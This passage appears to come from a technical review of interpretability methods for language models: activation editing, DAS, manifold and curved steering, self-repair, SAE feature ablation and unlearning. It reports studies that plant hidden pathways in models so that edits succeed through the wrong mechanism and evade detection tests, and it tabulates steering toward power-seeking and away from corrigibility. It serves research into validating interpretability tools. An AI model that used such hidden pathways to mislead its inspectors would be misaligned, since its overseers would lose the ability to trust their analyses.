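Distance did worse than guessing on this task in every model, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46 across all four kinds of pathway and two ways of measuring distance. Edits that worked through a planted pathway were typically closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit was enough to trigger a pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own computation often took a larger one. The result partly reflects their design, because they made the pathways strong. For the visible kinds, exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation shifted the logit difference by about 3.

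Reversing the distance score would not give a reliable detector. On the verb task, the AUROC was also below 0.5 in GPT-2 and Qwen, but between 0.47 and 0.62 in the Pythia models. A small distance therefore does not guarantee that an edit worked through the normal mechanism.

The clamping test looks at later layers instead. Liu and Chen first recorded the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer. They repeated the edited run with every neuron held within its range and calculated

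HPC = (lost logit difference) / (typical natural logit difference)

Hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) is set to 0 if clamping strengthens the answer. If an edit gives a logit difference of 4 in favour of "she", clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical natural difference is 3, then HPC is 1. Changes that have no effect on later layers score 0, however far they move the activation from the manifold.

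For the visible pathways, this test had an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 across all models and both tasks. This was expected, because the test checks for exactly the kind of abnormality that Liu and Chen planted, and they describe these cases as a sanity check. The in-range pathways are harder to detect, and clamping scored only 0.39–0.70 on them in the three larger models. Projecting each layer's activation onto nearby natural ones before clamping raised this to 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models and to 0.85 on Qwen's verb task. On the gender task, the score stayed near chance in Qwen and GPT-2, so detecting unnatural combinations of normal values remains an unsolved problem.

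### What learned directions find

DAS often relied on the planted pathways rather than the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways, the pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference in 81–100% of its successes on the gender task. On the verb task, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen.

Another experiment restricted DAS so that it could not use the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions along which activations vary most. If these directions contain the genuine signal, the restricted search should fail. In GPT-2 with visible pathways, it still changed the gender answer on 12–26% of examples, and every one of these successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. A high success rate for a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

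These results don't show how often hidden pathways matter in unmodified models. To estimate that, Liu and Chen counted successful edits with an HPC above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. With standard edits, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in every model and task. They then repeated restricted DAS, excluding only the ordinary DAS direction and the single direction of greatest variation. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successful edits from this run had an HPC above 1.

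Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of its 154 restricted successes (32%) had an HPC above 1, as did 47 of 155 (30%) when the search excluded four directions of greatest variation. On the gender task, the shares were 14% and 12%. All of these cases came from edits at the last token and involved ordinary neurons outside their usual range, not normally silent neurons.

The 30% applies to an unusual search that excludes the most obvious directions, so it doesn't estimate the rate for activation editing in general. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no known right answer to check them against and later layers can react to the clamping itself. The zeros are also limited evidence, because in models with planted pathways the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The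 test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention.

### Following the shape of natural activations

Some researchers try to prevent the problem by keeping edits on the manifold of natural activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and found that the seven averages form a loop in calendar order.

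A straight line between two days cuts across this loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be 22% of the radius from the centre, where there are no natural activations. Wurgaft and colleagues compared these straight lines with a smooth curve through the seven averages. They replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along each path and recorded the probability the model gave to each day.

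Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated tokens became more likely than any expected answer in some tasks. The table shows how far the outputs were from a curve fitted to the model's natural outputs, where lower is better.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
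|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

A researcher who used only straight lines might conclude that the model treats the days as unrelated categories. The curved path suggests that it represents them in order. But this order is partly built into the experiment, because a path from Tuesday to Friday that passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday should produce those answers on the way.

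The reverse experiment gives better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a smooth sequence of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to follow the curve. For the days of the week, the resulting path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for a straight line.

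The curve is also an approximation, since the model may never produce an activation halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Fitting it requires labelled answers, whereas *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the manifold from unlabelled activations and uses the same measure of how natural the outputs are.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, apply the idea to behaviours that have no obvious order. They map an activation into a space in which curved patterns become straighter, shift it there, map it back and restore what the mapping lost. Unlike in ordinary steering, the size and direction of the edit depend on the starting activation. The first two rows of the table show the largest increase in the probability of choosing the behaviour, in percentage points, and the other rows show the increase in a judge model's score out of 100.

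| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61.0 | 100 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

A researcher who used only linear steering would conclude that corrigibility in Phi is almost impossible to steer. With curved steering, it is the most steerable of the four multiple-choice behaviours tested. Across all eight behaviours and both models, however, curved steering had the larger effect in only 10 of 16 comparisons, the smaller in 5 and the same in 1.

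A larger effect doesn't show that an edit stayed on the manifold. Raval and colleagues tested how far edits strayed from it, using artificial data whose curvature they could set. When the curvature was high, their method departed about a third as far from the local surface as linear steering did.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) makes fewer assumptions about the manifold's shape. It trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce realistic activations. This model can move a steered activation back towards ones the language model might produce. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the loss of fluency under strong steering to increasing distance from the manifold, so this correction could prevent some of that loss. It would not necessarily rule out a hidden pathway, because distance at the edited site was a poor indicator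 of which successes relied on the wrong mechanism.

Researchers can also include the constraint when training a direction. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for the distance between an edited activation and the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In the Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the success rate. In an artificial task, training on this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with success rates above 99% in both cases. Across 30 training runs, directions with less divergence also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues caution that edits with reduced divergence may still involve a hidden pathway.

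Liu and Chen provide the clearest evidence that such a constraint can change a conclusion. In GPT-2 with visible planted pathways, they penalised DAS for unnatural activity in later layers. On the gender task, the penalty lowered the success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. Both searches would have looked successful, but only the penalised one found a direction that worked mostly through the model's own computation. The penalty did not fix the restricted search. It made that search succeed less often on the gender task, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still depended mainly on the planted pathways.

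## When removing a feature and adding it give different answers

Researchers often find that removing a feature changes nothing while adding it has a strong effect. In other cases, removing the feature destroys a behaviour that no amount of adding it can produce. Experimental design explains some of these differences. Researchers usually test removal (necessity) on prompts that already show the behaviour and addition (sufficiency) on prompts that don't, and they often add far more of the feature than there was to remove. But removal and addition can still give different answers when the sizes match, because of how the network responds.

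### Several carriers of the same information

In the OR circuit described earlier, removing either component alone has no effect. SAEs make such redundancy more likely because they often split one property into several features.

Suppose an SAE splits "speaks as an AI assistant" into three features, each with a strength of 2, and the model shows the trait whenever the strengths add up to at least 3. Removing one feature leaves a total of 4, so the trait remains. Removing two leaves 2, and the trait disappears. On a prompt where all three are inactive, adding 4 along one feature's direction produces the trait, but adding 2, the feature's normal strength, doesn't. Steering works here only because the edit is larger than the feature's normal contribution.

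*Many Are My Names* avoids ablation for this reason. The researchers looked for SAE features that distinguish three ways Gemma 3 4B can speak: as the default assistant, in an assigned role such as a talking dog, and through the characters of a story. They argue that feature splitting hides a feature's role, and that the model can recover information from one token after an edit removes it at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature "rarely changed the behavior we knew it was tied to". They give no numbers and don't explain how they knew which behavior a feature was tied to. If they knew from steering, they were assuming that steering gives the right answer.

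Their own method adds or subtracts twice a feature's highest observed activation at every token. They acknowledge that this is off-distribution, so they interpret only an effect's direction and consistency, not its size. But large edits easily produce consistent effects. When they ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, 36 passed in the early layer, 30 in the middle and 20 in the late layer.

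The kind of effect is better evidence. Some SAE features made the model step out of its role and talk like an AI assistant, but none of the 86 random directions that passed did this. If random directions did this as often as SAE features in the same layers, we would expect three or four cases. Most of those expected cases are in the early layer, so the control provides little evidence about the other two layers.

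Redundancy can explain a failed ablation, but it doesn't show that the model uses every feature that can steer it. The researchers assume that an SAE splits a typical feature into two or three parts, so ablating the related features together at all tokens would be a manageable test of their explanation.

### Compensation by later components

Later components can also change their outputs after a removal and restore part of what was lost, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues separated it from a similar-looking effect in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). In their simplified model, a component outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f:

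y = x + f(x, u)

Under erasure, f is −x, so y is always 0. Under self-repair, f is 0 if x equals u; otherwise, f is u. Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both cases, but adding to x gives different results. If u is 1 and a researcher adds 1 to x, y stays at 0 under erasure but rises from 1 to 3 under self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a small number of neurons. They thought it unlikely that one mechanism explains all self-repair.

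The naming task in GPT-2 small shows how much self-repair can hide. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing three name mover heads lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately. Holding the backups at their outputs from the unedited run while removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by a further 0.57.

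They rank possible backups by how much the effect of ablating each one grows once the main components are removed. This works well for the known backup heads, but over twelve other cases, the average rank correlation between this growth and directly measured repair was only 0.12.

"Backup" suggests a component that is idle until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation is usually a counterweight that was there all along. In their true/false experiment, 68 of 81 later units made a contribution to the verdict that followed a sloping line as the dose λ on the main neurons went from +1 (no edit) to −1 (a full swap):

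contribution = baseline + γ·λ

A unit with a negative slope γ counteracts the main neurons on the unedited run, and does so less as their signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues found 52 such units and 16 that reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to contributions at three doses also predicted those at two doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A unit that switched on at some threshold would not have fitted so well. The ratio of 52 to 16 may not be typical, because the researchers tested only units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

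Suppose the output is a + b, where a is normally 4 and b = 3 − 0.5a. Then b offsets half of any change in a, whether an intervention removes a or adds to it.

| Edit | a | b | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 5 | – |
| Remove a | 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Remove b | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Add 4 to a | 8 | −1 | 7 | +2 |

The counterweight halves the effect of both removing a and adding to it, so a linear counterweight can't explain why removal fails where an addition of the same size works. That difference requires a nonlinear response, which may occur under strong steering, since Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off beyond a full swap, and an edit that large could exceed what the counterweight can offset.

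The example also shows that the effect of removing two components together is hard to interpret. Removing both has an effect of 5, which is 1.7 times the sum of the separate effects, even though every part of this network was always active. The ratio of 1.9 for the name movers and their backups therefore doesn't prove that the backups were inactive on unedited runs, and their contribution of 0.57 on those runs suggests that they were at least partly active.

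Normalisation seems to play a minor part in both studies. *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze it, and the known backups still kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. But they moved neurons towards the values they take on an opposite statement, which need not shorten the residual stream. Deleting a large component does shorten it, so normalisation may matter more in deletion experiments.

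Counterweights and backups can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup heads contributed more with each removal, while heads that normally suppress the token the model is about to predict did so less and less, until they had almost stopped. Cutting the retrieval heads' output only from the direct inputs of selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so those backup heads must also react to changes that reach them by other routes.

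### When removal is only damage

When removing a feature destroys an answer, the removal may have disrupted the model in a way that has little to do with that feature. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) provides the clearest numbers. An attribution graph maps how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The paper's features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of the MLP blocks. Birardi and Paulo sorted these features into groups such as "Texas" or "Austin" and tested the groups by trying to replace one answer with another.

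The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To change the answer to "Sacramento", the intervention multiplied the features for Dallas, Texas and Austin by −2 and the corresponding California features by 20. The control used random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer.

| Questions about | Original answer gone, chosen features | Original answer gone, random features | New answer appears, chosen features | New answer appears, random features |
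|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more often than the chosen ones did. A researcher who measured only suppression would conclude that the random features better explain how the model answers these questions. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that almost any sufficiently large disruption can suppress an answer, but producing a new one requires features that encode it, because the new answer has to become more likely than every alternative.

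The first half of the edit is called ablation, but a negative multiplier reverses a feature instead of removing it. Every edit also included the strong amplification. In the control, this step amplified random features, which could by itself account for many of the lost answers. The rates therefore show that a suppressed answer means little after a large edit, but not how often zeroing random features would also suppress answers. Measuring that would require running the first half of the edit alone.

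After tuning, the chosen features still produced the new answer much more often than random features did. When Birardi and Paulo picked the best combination of feature groups and the best strength for each pair, the chosen features produced the new answer in 72.8%, 77.8%, 41.7% and 18.9% of cases, in the order of the table. Random features, with the best of three draws and tuned strengths, reached 0.7%, 0.0%, 7.6% and 1.1%. The 0.7% is puzzling, because the best of three draws can't be lower than the 4.6% for a single draw under the same scoring. The chosen features also had more combinations to pick from. Neither problem is big enough to explain the gap.

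Removing the same number of features can do different amounts of damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a stricter control for its claim about backup heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal harmed the task and changed the output probabilities. The method scored about 0.94 at identifying the known backups after the name movers were removed, but only 0.40 after the matched sets were removed, where guessing gives 0.5. How the backups responded therefore depended on which heads were missing, not just on how badly the model was disrupted.

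### Zero and negative values in unlearning

Unlearning research tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, so a feature that carries that knowledge should be a good one to remove. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this on hazardous biology questions. One feature in Gemma 2B responds to text about natural selection and reached a strength of 10.88 on these questions. They took a question whose correct answer was A and clamped the feature wherever it was active.

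With the feature set to 0, the model still gave A a probability above 99%, and setting it to −5 made little difference. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift from A to C, and at about −18 to −20 the model gave C more than 99%. Performance on unrelated questions did not drop for values down to −30. Farrell and colleagues conclude that zeroing features is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. However, the only evidence they cite that zeroing fails is this one feature on this one question.

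Clamping a feature to a negative value does more than remove it. Where the feature's strength is 10.88, a clamp at −20 subtracts 30.88 units along its direction, and only 35% of that subtraction removes the feature. Where the strength is 2, only 9% does. The rest makes the feature's contribution negative, which the SAE cannot represent because its strengths are never negative. The edit might still act through the parts of the model that normally use the feature, or it might disrupt the model whenever biology comes up.

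Farrell and colleagues tested the second possibility on groups of features. They intervened when the original features were active, but wrote along the directions of random features. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced much less unlearning and more side effects, so the directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. The features there seem to have served mainly as detectors of biology text, so the success of the negative clamp is almost no evidence of what their directions represent in the model.

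The wrong answers are also ambiguous. Across all 24 orderings of the four options, the edited model got 5 right and 19 wrong, close to the 6 right answers that guessing would give. This fits lost knowledge, but it also fits a switch to a different belief, which the model's confidence in C might suggest. Checking whether the model chose the same statement each time it was wrong would help distinguish the two.

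If redundancy explains why setting a feature to zero fails, removing many features at once should work without negative values. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, provide some evidence for this. They fine-tuned four small models on facts about fictitious authors, then damped the 50 to 500 SAE features most specific to one author. The damping reduced the most specific feature to 1.8% of its strength and left the least specific of the selected features at full strength. Loss on questions about that author rose 2.0 to 2.3 times as much as loss on questions about other authors in GPT-2 Small, and 3.1 to 6.1 times as much in Llama 3.2 1B, depending on SAE size.

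A ratio of 6 could describe two very small increases, so these ratios don't show that the models lost the facts. Damping also changes an activation most where the features are strongest, and Hatua and colleagues chose features that were stronger on the target author, so some selectivity was expected from the method itself. They also replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction, which can raise the loss by itself. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) uses two controls that would help here: a run with the reconstruction but no suppressed feature, and a run that suppresses a random feature.

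### When neither edit works

In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) looked for features behind calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They ablated 300 SAE features one at a time while a model answered multiple-choice questions. Each ablation changed the calibration error by 0.0125 percentage points on average. They then steered with the features that had seemed most helpful in the ablations. Steering with the best 128 lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised the calibration error by 0.14 points.

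A probe trained on the same kind of activations did much better, cutting calibration error by about half on average across three models. Miao and colleagues conclude that information about correctness is spread too thinly over many features for any single one to matter.

That may be true, but the two failures are weak evidence for it. If the effects of the 300 ablations added up, ablating all the features together would change the calibration error by 3.75 points, which is substantial. The steering was also very gentle. It rescaled each feature by adding an amount proportional to its current strength, so inactive features stayed inactive. The weights of all the selected features summed to one, so with 128 features and an overall factor of 1, the average feature grew by less than 1%. Miao and colleagues don't report the factor they used for this test.

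The probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, because the probe never edits an activation. It reads the activations for each answer option, predicts how far the model's probability is from the truth, and corrects the probability after the model has finished. Linear probes did about as well as nonlinear ones, so the researchers could have tested whether the model uses this information by projecting out a linear probe's direction or adding it.

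### What each pattern of results permits

| Result | Conclusion it permits | Other explanations | Edits that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | The feature can influence the behaviour on both sets of prompts | General damage from the removal, an oversized addition | Removal of random sets that do equal damage, addition at natural size |
| Only removal works | The model needs something that the edit took away | General damage, a constant contribution, a missing partner, an output already at its ceiling | Mean ablation, addition of the feature together with its likely partners |
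| Only addition works | Later layers can respond to this direction | Redundancy, self-repair, a feature the model doesn't use | Removal of the whole group, removal with later components frozen |
| Neither works | These edits had no detectable effect on these prompts | Edits that were too small, information spread over many features, erasure by later components | Removal of all candidates together, the same test on a feature known to work |

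When adding component A produces a behaviour but removing A doesn't stop it, also removing a second component B reveals a hidden dependence. This doesn't show whether B is redundant with A or compensates for its loss, because the behaviour would disappear in either case. Freezing B at its normal output while removing A can separate the two explanations. If B already carried the same information, the behaviour survives. If B has to change its output to compensate, the behaviour weakens, as it did with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

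Group removals need their own controls, because removing more components does more general damage. Suppose removing A has no effect, removing A with four related features lowers a score from 10 to 3, and removing A with four random features that disturb unrelated text equally lowers it to 9. The related features then matter specifically for this behaviour. If removing the random group also lowered the score to 3, the result would not be evidence of redundancy. If removing the whole related group didn't lower the score, but a large addition along A still worked, the most likely explanation would be that the model can respond to the direction but doesn't rely on it for these prompts.
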